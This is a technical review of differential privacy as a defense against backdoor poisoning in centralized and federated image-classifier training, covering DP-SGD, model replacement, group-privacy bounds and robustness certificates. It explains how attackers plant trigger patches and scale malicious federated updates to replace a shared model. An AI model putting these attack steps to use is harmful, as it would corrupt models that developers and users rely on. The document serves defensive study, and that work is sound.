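# Differential privacy noise as a defense against backdoor poisoning in centralized and federated training

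## Backdoors, differential privacy and federated learning

A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record in a dataset can change the result of a computation. In machine learning, developers usually enforce it by capping the effect of each training example and adding random noise. Researchers devised differential privacy to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. Since about 2018 they have also tried it against backdoors, because they reason that a backdoor has to enter the model through somebody's data or training updates, and that differential privacy weakens the effect of both.

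### A patch in the corner of a digit

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened either one pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a false label (a patched seven might be labeled "one"). They then trained an ordinary image classifier on the originals and copies together. The bottom right corner is dark in every genuine image, so an unaltered image could not set off the trigger by accident.

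The resulting network classified ordinary digits about as well as one trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. Compared with a baseline network that was 99.5% accurate, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell slightly. The network failed to give patched images the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. In a variant that made the network read every patched digit as the next one up, some first-layer filters specialized in detecting the patch. The attack still worked when patched images made up only 10% of the training set. A developer who tests such a model on held-out data will see a normal score, because the held-out images carry no patch.

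NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks that degrade a model on all inputs "availability poisoning". These are easier to notice than backdoors because developers can usually detect them by monitoring ordinary measures such as accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose the inputs later by adding the trigger to new ones once the model is in use.

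Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call "backdoor accuracy", is the share of triggered test inputs that the model gives the attacker's target label. A defense has to lower ASR while keeping clean accuracy high. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) put a four-by-four-pixel patch on half the training images of one MNIST digit. Their undefended model reached 98.92% clean accuracy and an ASR of 100%. The poisoning rate, the share of training samples that are poisoned, was 50% within that class but about 5% across the whole training set, and papers differ in which figure they report.

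*BadNets* assumes that the attacker is a dishonest company that a customer hired to train a model. The company can change any training setting, so no safeguard inside the training algorithm helps. Experiments with differential privacy on pooled data assume a weaker attacker, who slips samples into the dataset of a developer who then trains honestly.

### What differential privacy limits

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the method that most of these experiments use. They start from the standard definition. Two datasets are adjacent if one contains a single record that the other lacks. A randomized training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets $d$ and $d'$ and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

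$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta.$$

Training is random, so the same data can yield many different models, each with some probability. The inequality limits how much one record can change those probabilities. Let $S$ be the set of models that read a patched seven as a "one", and suppose that training without any patched images produces such a model 1% of the time. If an attacker adds one patched image and $\varepsilon$ is 1, that probability can rise to at most about 2.7%. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times the original 1%, which is far above 100% and therefore rules nothing out.

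$\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean a stronger guarantee. $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the plain $\varepsilon$ limit fails, and Abadi and colleagues prefer it to be smaller than one divided by the number of records. The definition doesn't depend on what a record contains, so the guarantee covers a mislabeled, patched image just as it covers a clean one. This is why security researchers took an interest.

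### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to change its error fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Abadi and colleagues' version, DP-SGD, changes what happens between the gradient and the step:

1. Draw a random group of training examples, with expected size $L$.
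2. For each example $x_i$ in the group, compute its own gradient $g(x_i)$.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$, the clipping bound: $\bar g(x_i) = g(x_i) / \max(1, \lVert g(x_i)\rVert_2 / C)$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by $L$.
5. Move the parameters against this noisy average, by an amount that the learning rate sets.

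With $C = 1$, clipping leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged and scales a gradient of length 8 down to length 1, keeping its direction. Developers often clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and then clipping once, after averaging, is usually enough. For privacy, they have to clip each example's gradient before averaging, because only this gives each example a fixed maximum effect on the sum.

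The factor $\sigma$, called the noise multiplier, is the ratio of the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate to the largest norm that a single example's gradient can have after clipping. At $\sigma = 1$, the two are equal.

A training run repeats this step thousands of times, and each repetition uses some of the privacy budget. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant to add up the total. In their example, each group holds 1% of the data, the noise multiplier is 4, $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$ and training runs for 10,000 steps. The moments accountant gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.26, compared with about 9.34 from the best earlier method, for the same noise and the same trained model. Clipping and noise act on the gradients from an attacker's patched images, and $\varepsilon$ is a bound calculated afterwards from the clipping and noise. Two experiments that report the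 same $\varepsilon$ may therefore have treated the poisoned gradients quite differently.

### Federated averaging and model replacement

So far, one developer has held all the data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning for data that is better left where it is, such as the photos and typed messages on people's phones. A server coordinates the devices, called clients, and never receives their data.

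Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, often with several passes, and returns the updated model. The server then averages the returned models, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

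A malicious client could simply train on patched images and return what comes out. This achieves little, because averaging with the honest clients cancels most of it and later rounds wash out the rest. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found a much stronger attack, which they named model replacement. They write the server's update as

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right),$$

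where $G^t$ is the shared model at round $t$, $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that client $i$ returns, $m$ is the number of clients in the round, $n$ is the number of clients overall and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. The attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants the next shared model to be $X$. Late in training the honest clients' changes are small and roughly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them and submit

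$$\tilde L = G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G^t).$$

The server multiplies the difference by $\eta/n$, and the two factors cancel, leaving $X$. An attacker who does not know $n$ or $\eta$ can raise the scaling factor each round and check whether the backdoor works.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients and a scaling factor of 100. Their triggers were features of the scene, such as green paint on a car, so nobody had to edit an image to set off the backdoor. The target label was "bird". One malicious client, selected in one round, immediately raised the ASR to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest clients kept training. Without the scaling, poisoned data failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

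They also tried a pixel pattern like the one in *BadNets*. Model replacement worked again, while plain data poisoning left the ASR at 10%. A model with no backdoor would score the same, because a tenth of the test images show birds. The baseline ASR is therefore above zero when the triggered test set includes images of the target class.

A server has few ways to detect any of this. It never receives the training data, so it cannot check that data for patches. Many federated systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update, so the server cannot identify a submission that is a hundred times too large.

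### Whose influence the noise limits, and who adds it

In DP-SGD on pooled data, one record is one training example, so the guarantee is record-level. This fits federated learning poorly, because a single phone may hold thousands of examples. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) therefore calls two datasets adjacent when they differ in all the examples of one user. This gives client-level protection, which limits the influence of everything a client contributes. Group privacy, which extends a record-level guarantee to many records, would in principle do the same, but $\varepsilon$ would be prohibitively large. The paper's algorithm clips each user's whole update to a fixed maximum length, averages the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise to the average.

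With enough users, the loss in accuracy can be very small. On a dataset of 763,430 users, a next-word predictor trained with differential privacy matched the 17.5% accuracy of the non-private version, at $\varepsilon = 4.6$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$. This required sampling about 5,000 users per round instead of 100, and roughly 60 times the computation. A federation of a few hundred clients has too few participants to sample at that scale.

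Either the server or the clients can add the noise. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compares the two options as defenses against backdoors. In central DP, the server clips the clients' updates and adds noise to their aggregate, so clients must trust the server with their updates and trust it to add the noise properly. In local DP, each client adds noise before it sends anything, so it does not need to trust the server. For local DP, Naseri and colleagues had each client run DP-SGD on its own data, which protects individual records but does not limit the client's overall influence on the model.

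| Arrangement | Who clips and adds noise | Whose influence it limits | Who must be honest for the defense to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on pooled data | The developer, at every training step | One training example | The developer |
| Central DP | The server, once per round | One client with all its data | The server |
| Local DP with DP-SGD | Each client, during its own training | One example on that client | Every client |

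NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* describes the general trade-off between central and local noise. Central noise gives the best accuracy for a given privacy guarantee but requires a trustworthy central party. Local noise removes that requirement but reduces accuracy, because every participant adds enough noise for its own guarantee and the total is much larger. Privacy engineers worry about a curious server, but in a backdoor attack the suspect is a client, and local DP relies on that client to do the clipping and add the noise.

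### Why people expected it to work

By definition, differential privacy limits how much a single record can change the distribution of trained models, so an attacker who controls a handful of records can barely change it either, whatever those records contain. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved this for a worst-case attacker in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* and found that the protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. The argument therefore applies less well to the corner patch, which is added to half of one MNIST class, or around 3,000 images. It fits client-level protection better, since a malicious client counts as one unit however many patched images it holds.

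The other argument concerns the mechanics of training and does not require calculating $\varepsilon$. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. This is plausible for an image of a seven with a trigger patch and the label "one", which contradicts what the model has learned from correctly labeled sevens. Clipping shrinks these large gradients, and noise obscures their direction. Hong and colleagues found that DP-SGD reduced the effect of some poisoning attacks even at settings too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so a small $\varepsilon$ cannot explain the protection in those cases.

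Model replacement looks like the ideal case for this second line of thought, because an update scaled up a hundredfold is highly unusual and clipping removes the scaling. However, NIST's taxonomy rates clipping and differential privacy as only a partial remedy for malicious updates, and they usually reduce accuracy. One reason for caution is that DP-SGD clips each gradient separately but adds noise only once, to the sum. If fifty patched images land in the same group and all push the model toward the same false label, their clipped gradients can add up to fifty times the clipping bound, while the amount of noise stays the same.

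## What a privacy guarantee promises against a trigger

Group privacy turns a guarantee for one training record into a weaker guarantee for many, which gives an explicit limit on how often a trigger can work.

### The limit for k poisoned records

Let $S$ again be the set of models that give one triggered input, such as a particular patched seven, the attacker's target label, and let $p_0$ be the chance that training on clean data produces a model in $S$. Now add poisoned records one at a time, and write $p_i$ for the same chance after $i$ of them. Each dataset is adjacent to the one before it, so the definition of differential privacy applies at every step:

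$$p_i \le e^{\varepsilon} p_{i-1} + \delta.$$

Applying this $k$ times gives

$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} p_0 + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta.$$

The fraction in front of $\delta$ is the sum $1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$, because each new step also multiplies the $\delta$ terms from earlier steps by $e^{\varepsilon}$.

The general form comes from Ma and colleagues, who give the attacker a cost function that scores the trained model and prove a limit on how far $k$ changes to the data can lower the expected cost. Setting the cost to −1 when the triggered input gets the target label, and to 0 otherwise, gives the formula above. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the training algorithm and the noise distribution, and lacks only the noise values drawn during training. The limit therefore holds for any trigger and any way of making the poisoned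 records.

Averaging the inequality over a set of triggered test inputs gives the same limit for the expected ASR. The limit applies to the average over possible training runs, so a single run can exceed it. Altering an existing image to poison it amounts to one removal and one addition, so each altered image counts twice under the add-or-remove definition of adjacency.

Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker needs at least $(\ln \tau)/\varepsilon$ poisoned records to multiply the attack's starting chance of success by $\tau$. Raising that chance from 1% to 90% takes at least five records at $\varepsilon = 1$ and at least 45 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Auditors use the same inequality in reverse to infer a minimum $\varepsilon$ from an attack's measured success.

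### One client or 300 images

Suppose a model trained on clean data gives the triggered input the target label 1% of the time. The table shows the limit for different guarantees and amounts of poison, ignoring $\delta$.

| Guarantee | Poisoned units | Multiplier | Limit on the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-level, ε = 3 | 1 client | $e^{3} \approx 20$ | about 20% |
| Client-level, ε = 3 | 2 clients | $e^{6} \approx 403$ | none |
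| Record-level, ε = 1 | 4 images | $e^{4} \approx 55$ | about 55% |
| Record-level, ε = 1 | 5 images | $e^{5} \approx 148$ | none |
| Record-level, ε = 1 | 300 images | $e^{300} \approx 10^{130}$ | none |

Client-level protection with an $\varepsilon$ of 3 restrains the attacker here and record-level protection with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 does not, even though the smaller $\varepsilon$ looks like the stronger guarantee. A malicious client with 300 patched images counts as one unit under client-level protection, whereas the same images in a pooled dataset count as 300 units under record-level protection, despite making up only 0.5% of MNIST. Lowering the limit for those 300 images to 20% would take a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 0.01.

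An attack that poisons 300 images can still fail, even though the guarantee sets no limit on its success. Ma and colleagues tried their own attacks on two simpler kinds of private learner, which add noise to the training objective or to the finished model, and the attacks achieved less than the theory allows. Razmi and colleagues call the bound loose and point out that nobody had checked it against DP-SGD or practical backdoors. Only experiments can show whether the defense works against poisoning on this scale.

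### How many malicious clients a federation can tolerate

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used group privacy to produce certificates. A certificate in this sense is a proof, for one test input, that no group of $k$ malicious clients could have changed the answer, whatever attack they chose. It applies to the average answer over many training runs. Let $F_A$ be the average confidence in the top class and $F_B$ the average confidence in the runner-up. If we leave out $\delta$, the malicious clients can shrink $F_A$ by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and inflate $F_B$ by at most the same factor. With $\delta$ included, the answer is safe as long as $k$ is below

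$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

With confidences of 95% and 5% and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.63, $K$ is about 2.3, so the answer is safe against two malicious clients.

Lowering $\varepsilon$ would raise $K$ if the model's confidences stayed the same, but the extra noise makes the model less sure of its answers, so beyond some point more privacy reduces the number of attackers it can tolerate. In the main MNIST experiment, 200 clients trained a model to tell zeros from ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.63$, the certificates covered up to about four malicious clients, and clean accuracy was 97%. The $\delta$ term matters in a federation this small. Xie and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0029 for 200 clients, and with that value even a perfectly confident model would have a $K$ of only 4.5.

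Results were worse on harder tasks. For telling airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, the budget that tolerated the most clients was about 0.145. At that budget, the average model was 64% accurate, compared with 82% without differential privacy and 50% for guessing. For classifying tweets as positive or negative, the best budget was about 0.224, and accuracy was 55% at almost exactly that level. The number of tolerated clients also fell when clients' data differed more from one another.

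A second CIFAR-10 experiment combined the predictions of 100 separately trained models, which improved accuracy. Certified accuracy here is the share of test images that the combined model classifies correctly with a certificate that covers the stated number of malicious clients.

| ε | Clean accuracy | Certified, 2 clients | Certified, 3 clients | Certified, 5 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.05% | 17.65% | 1.4% | 0% |
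| 0.65 | 87.35% | 28.15% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 0.53 | 86.45% | 37.75% | 11.45% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.85% | 0.35% |

Almost no image has a certificate against five malicious clients, which make up 2.5% of this federation, although measured accuracy held up well under the attacks that Xie and colleagues ran.

These client-level certificates hold even under model replacement, provided the server is honest. The same paper also gives record-level certificates for ten clients that each run DP-SGD, but these hold only if the malicious clients follow the training procedure and tamper only with their data.

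The client-level certificate covers far more poisoned data than the record-level one. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4 on MNIST, the record-level certificate tolerated about 12 poisoned images. The client-level certificate tolerated about five clients, which Xie and colleagues equate with roughly 1,250 images. That figure looks high, because MNIST has only about 12,700 zeros and ones to share among 200 clients, and five equal shares would come to about 320. Even 320 images is more than 25 times the record-level figure.

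### A clean model may already respond to the trigger

Xie and colleagues computed certified accuracy on ordinary test images. Their certificates therefore show that a few malicious clients cannot change the model's predictions on images without the trigger, but a backdoor leaves those predictions unchanged anyway.

The limit at the start of this section does concern triggered inputs. It compares how a model trained on clean data and one trained on poisoned data classify the same patched seven, but nothing in it keeps $p_0$ small. An attacker can look for a pattern that already misleads ordinary models, such as a few bright strokes that make a seven resemble a one. If the pattern misleads clean-trained models 40% of the time, the limit for a single malicious client at $\varepsilon = 3$ is 20 times 40%, or 800%, so it does not restrict the attack.

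A developer wants to know whether the poisoned model will classify the patched seven as a clean model would classify the plain one. Both the training data and the image differ between these cases. Differential privacy in training limits only the effect of the changed data, which is all a guarantee against poisoning covers. A guarantee against backdoors must also cover the changed image.

If the trigger is known in advance, its effect on clean models can be measured. Xie and colleagues use this measurement in a second kind of certificate, based on the model's average loss on triggered images when the target label counts as correct. A high loss means that the backdoor works badly. They measure the loss for models trained on clean data and then calculate how far $k$ malicious clients could lower it. If the clean model's loss stays the same, a smaller $\varepsilon$ always gives a better certificate.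 However, real attackers do not reveal their triggers in advance, so a general guarantee has to hold for every trigger in some class.

### Adding noise to the test image as well

In May 2026, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues published such a guarantee in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. It covers an attacker who can both add or remove up to $R$ training records and change the test image by a distance of up to $\rho$, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels.

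DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients during training, and the developer adds Gaussian noise to each test image before classifying it. The final prediction is the most common answer across many trained models and many noisy copies of the image. The image noise limits the trigger's influence, just as the gradient noise limits the influence of the poisoned records. For example, a plain seven and a seven with a faint trigger patch become hard to tell apart once both are noisy, and differential privacy can quantify how hard.

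Since both sources of noise have a description in the same terms, the paper can combine them into a single guarantee. A training procedure satisfies many pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at once, and the privacy profile $\delta(\varepsilon)$ lists the smallest $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. Let $p_1$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer before any attack, and $p_2$ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. With $\delta(\varepsilon)$ as the profile for the training changes and the image change together, the prediction cannot change if

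$$\max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr) + \max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr) > 1.$$

The first term rearranges the definition of differential privacy to give the lowest probability to which an attack could push the top answer. The second is the lowest probability of getting any answer except the runner-up. If the two add up to more than 1, the top answer remains more likely than the runner-up. Saxena and colleagues check this for all $R+1$ ways of splitting $R$ changes into additions and removals.

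Saxena and colleagues also avoid multiplying $\varepsilon$ by the number of poisoned records. Each DP-SGD step uses only a small random group, so most poisoned records are absent from most steps. In the MNIST experiments, each image has about a 0.2% chance of landing in a given group, so 300 poisoned images would contribute fewer than one per step on average. The calculation uses the probability of each possible number of poisoned records in a group, and assumes that each one present can shift the sum of gradients by a full clipping bound. An earlier certificate for DP-SGD wrongly assumed that a whole group of poisoned records could shift the sum by only one clipping bound. Saxena and colleagues corrected this error before comparing that certificate with their own.

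Saxena and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an image classifier pretrained on ordinary photographs, a noise multiplier of 3, a clipping bound of 1 and groups of 128 images. They plot certified accuracy against the number of training images added or removed, with a separate curve for each size of change to the test image. When only the training data changed, their method certified more than the earlier DP-SGD analysis.

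In the paper's approximation, a DP-SGD step at these settings behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the chance that a record lands in the group. Over $T$ steps, $R$ poisoned records then produce a total shift of $R\gamma\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ standard deviations. A trigger of size $\rho$ adds a shift of $\rho$ divided by the standard deviation of the test noise, and the combined shift is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two shifts. If 99% of noisy runs agree on an answer, that answer is safe as long as the combined shift stays below about 2.33 standard deviations. For eight passes through MNIST, the limit is about 53 poisoned images if the attacker leaves the test image alone, and about 48 if the trigger is as large as the standard deviation of the test noise. Both limits are still far below the 300 images from the earlier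 example.

The size of the trigger is a tighter restriction. In one of the MNIST experiments, the attacker could change the test image by a distance of 0.2. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning one black pixel white is a distance of 1, and turning a four-by-four black patch white is a distance of 4. By the same approximation, extending the certificate to that patch would take test noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.7 on every pixel, which is more than the whole range from black to white and would hide the digit. The certificate therefore suits faint triggers much better than the corner patches in *BadNets*. It suits triggers like the green cars of Bagdasaryan and colleagues even less, because recoloring a whole car changes the image by a very large distance.

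Certificates of this kind also take a lot of computation, because estimating the probabilities behind each one requires training many models. Xie and colleagues used 1,000 for their main certified-accuracy results. Releasing or querying all of the models also increases the privacy loss. In a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained 70 models at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.145 each, which brought the total $\varepsilon$ to about 10 for the people whose data they used, and certified up to about four malicious clients at 80% statistical confidence.

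## How clipping and noise act on poisoned gradients

When DP-SGD stops a backdoor that its privacy guarantee does not cover, the cause may be clipping, noise or slower learning. Clipping and noise both slow learning, so training may end before the model has learned the trigger. If clipping is the main cause, a developer can leave out the noise and keep more accuracy. If slower learning is the main cause, the backdoor may appear when someone trains the model for longer.

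### A steady push against random noise

Suppose a developer trains on MNIST's 60,000 images in random batches of $B = 200$, and a share $p = 1\%$ of the images carry a trigger patch and the attacker's label. Each batch then contains $pB = 2$ poisoned images on average. Assume that every poisoned gradient is at least as long as the clipping bound $C$, so its length after clipping is $C$, and that all poisoned gradients point in the same direction throughout training.

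Under these assumptions, the poisoned images add $pBC$ to the sum of gradients at every step, and after $T$ steps they have added $TpBC$. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ at each step, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. Each draw is independent, so positive and negative draws partly cancel, and the total over $T$ steps has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{T}\sigma C$. The ratio of the push to the noise is

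$$\frac{T\,pBC}{\sqrt{T}\,\sigma C} = \frac{\sqrt{T}\,pB}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $T = 18{,}000$, or 60 passes through the data, the ratio is about 268. This ratio is the shift in Saxena and colleagues' certificates, which guarantee an answer with 99% agreement only up to a shift of about 2.33.

At any single step, only the noise component along the poisoned direction acts on the poisoned push. In a model with a million parameters, the whole noise vector is about $1{,}000C$ long and the push is $2C$, but the noise is spread over a million directions, so its total length overstates its effect on the push.

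Noise can hide the push from one or two poisoned images, which give ratios of about 0.45 and 0.9. The developer would need a noise multiplier of 268 to bring the ratio for all 600 images down to 1. Noise of ordinary strength therefore does not hide a steady push at a poisoning rate of 1%.

Whether the factor $\sqrt{T}$ favors the attacker in long training runs depends on what the developer holds fixed. Xu and Chen (2026) note in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* that under a fixed privacy budget, the variance of the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of steps. The noise multiplier then also grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so the ratio doesn't change with the length of training.

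Measurements from privacy auditing support the illustration's treatment of noise. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses canaries, which are records that an auditor plants to test a privacy guarantee, and scores each one at its own coordinate. Scores for canaries left out of training followed the bell curve that DP-SGD's noise alone would produce, apart from small deviations in the extreme tails. The ordinary training data had no measurable effect on these scores.

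### Whether poisoned gradients stay large and aligned

Hong and colleagues tracked the size and direction of poisoned gradients on FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. They first trained a network with two hidden layers on clean data. They then added images amounting to 1% of the training set, each labeled "coat" and marked with a white square in the top left corner, and trained for 20 more passes. The squares ranged from one pixel to 14 by 14 pixels.

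The differences in size and direction were clear in the early passes. The gap in size was probably wider because training started from a network that already classified clean images well, and such a network has small clean gradients. Both differences shrank as training went on. By the end, the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient size and the cosine similarity were both close to zero. Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the patch with little disturbance to what it had already learned.

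They tested the defense against mislabeled images and attacks on individual test images, without an inserted trigger, so they did not measure whether DP-SGD lowers the ASR of such a patch. Razmi and colleagues nevertheless describe the paper's outcome on backdoors as "not promising". The gradient measurements therefore help explain a backdoor defense but are not evidence that one works.

The effect of clipping and noise also depends on whether poisoned gradients point in similar directions. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defenses, measured this on CIFAR-10 with a trigger that blends a faint pattern into the whole image. For each parameter, it divided the square of the average gradient by the variance across images, so the ratio is high when most images push the parameter the same way. Poisoned images had much higher ratios than clean ones at every poisoning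 rate and trigger strength tested, especially early in training, and their gradients were also much larger. This is likely because poisoned images all push the model toward one label, while clean images push it toward ten. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a fixed trigger makes gradients add up across a batch, while gradients from the varied features of clean images partly cancel.

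The alignment assumption is reasonable for a fixed trigger, but the assumption about gradient size fails once the model has learned the trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives the same effect in a mathematical model of a classifier, where the gradient along the trigger direction fades as the poisoned samples become easy to classify. The figure of 268 therefore overstates the total push over a long run. The smaller push doesn't mean the model is safe, because the gradients shrink as a result of the backdoor already being in place. If noise later weakens the backdoor, the loss on the poisoned images rises, their gradients grow again and training restores the backdoor.

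### How clipping changes the balance

The clipping bound cancels out of the ratio in the illustration because the noise scales with the bound. Clipping does affect how the poisoned gradients compare with the clean ones.

In an example batch, two poisoned gradients of length 8 point the same way. The other 198 gradients are clean, have length 0.5, and mostly cancel, so their sum is a tenth as long as it would be if they were aligned.

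| Clipping bound | Poisoned sum | Clean sum | Poisoned sum relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 9.9 | 162% |
| 1 | 2 | 9.9 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9.9 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.98 | 10% |

Clipping at 0.5 removes the entire size advantage of the poisoned gradients. Lowering the bound further doesn't change the relative influence of poisoned and clean gradients. It only shortens the training steps, unless the developer raises the learning rate to compensate. The poisoned images still have ten times the influence that their 1% share would suggest, because their gradients point in similar directions and clipping preserves direction. Poisoned gradients can also regain a size advantage later in training, when the clean gradients fall below the bound but those from any poisoned images the model has not yet learned still reach it.

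*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) examined why private training tends to be less accurate for small groups in the data. Clipping systematically reduces the influence of underrepresented or complex groups, and this bias compounds over training, while errors from noise tend to cancel out. Patched images are a small group with large gradients, so the bias also reduces their influence, which helps the defender. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) reports that tighter clipping weakens the backdoor signal in federated training with DP-SGD.

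Clipped poisoned gradients can still implant a backdoor if clean gradients don't oppose them. In a fully connected network, the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the brightness of its input pixel. The corner of a clean MNIST image is black, so clean images contribute nothing to the gradients of the weights connected to it, and even heavily clipped poisoned gradients can build up those weights over thousands of steps. Clean images affect the later layers, but the near-zero cosine similarity that Hong and colleagues measured suggests that clean and poisoned gradients conflict only mildly there. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* similarly finds that an attack of a given strength works best along directions in which the clean data vary least.

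### Noise alone and clipping alone

*Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) argues that differential privacy itself is no defense, and that the successes of DP-SGD probably come from clipping. The paper's attack has no trigger. The attacker picks one test image and replaces five training records with mislabeled copies of it. The model is logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell threes from fives in MNIST.

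They score a defense by the loss $\ell$ on the attacker's chosen image:

$$V = \frac{\ell(\text{defended, poisoned}) - \ell(\text{undefended, clean})}{\ell(\text{undefended, poisoned}) - \ell(\text{undefended, clean})}.$$

A score of 0 means the defended model does as well on that image as an ordinary, unattacked model. A score of 1 means the defense doesn't help, and a score above 1 means the model does worse on that image than it would with no defense.

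Oprea and Jagielski studied noise and clipping separately. For noise, they used objective perturbation, which adds a single random term to the training objective and does not modify individual gradients. For clipping, they ran DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of zero.

| Training | Setting | Median $V$ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation | ε = 0.5 | 27.28 | 91.4% |
| Objective perturbation | ε = 1 | 16.52 | 94.9% |
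| Objective perturbation | ε = 2 | 9.23 | 97.2% |
| Clipping only | C = 0.05 | 5.67 | 88.0% |
| Clipping only | C = 0.1 | 1.95 | 93.0% |
| Clipping only | C = 0.2 | 0.24 | 94.7% |
| Clipping only | C = 0.4 | 0.94 | 95.3% |

Stronger privacy made the chosen images more vulnerable. Clipping did better, but even the best bound, 0.2, beat ordinary training in only 60% of cases, and a bound of 0.05 did considerably more harm than good.

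The score includes damage from the defense as well as the attack, because it compares the defended model with an undefended model on clean data. Noise that makes the model worse at recognizing threes raises $V$ even if the five poisoned copies have no effect. Oprea and Jagielski defend this choice by arguing that a misclassified image is misclassified whatever the cause, and they found that the images easiest to poison were also the ones that privacy harmed most (a correlation of −0.83 on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 1$). This reasoning applies poorly to backdoors because, with ten classes, many of the errors caused by noise will be labels other than the attacker's target, and those do not count toward ASR.

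They also never ran DP-SGD with noise, so the comparison is between two different algorithms. Applying the illustration to their setting suggests that noise would have mattered. MNIST has about 11,500 threes and fives, and they trained for 20 passes in batches of 250, or roughly 920 steps. With five poisoned records and a noise multiplier of 1, the ratio of push to noise is about 3.3, small enough for noise to blur the attack in some runs. Their view that noise contributes little is more convincing for a backdoor at a poisoning rate of 1%, where the ratio is 268, than for the five-copy attack they tested. They acknowledge that experiments on backdoors in federated learning and in larger networks had found benefits that their results do not explain.

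### Slower learning

Models usually learn triggers sooner than they learn the ordinary task, so DP-SGD would be a poor defense if it slowed all learning by the same factor. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested nine attacks and found that training loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in the first few passes through the data for every attack. *BackdoorBench* found the same pattern in most of its runs. The exceptions were small corner patches, which the model learned more slowly than the clean images, probably because random changes to the training images disrupted the patch. Models also learn a trigger more slowly when fewer training examples carry it.

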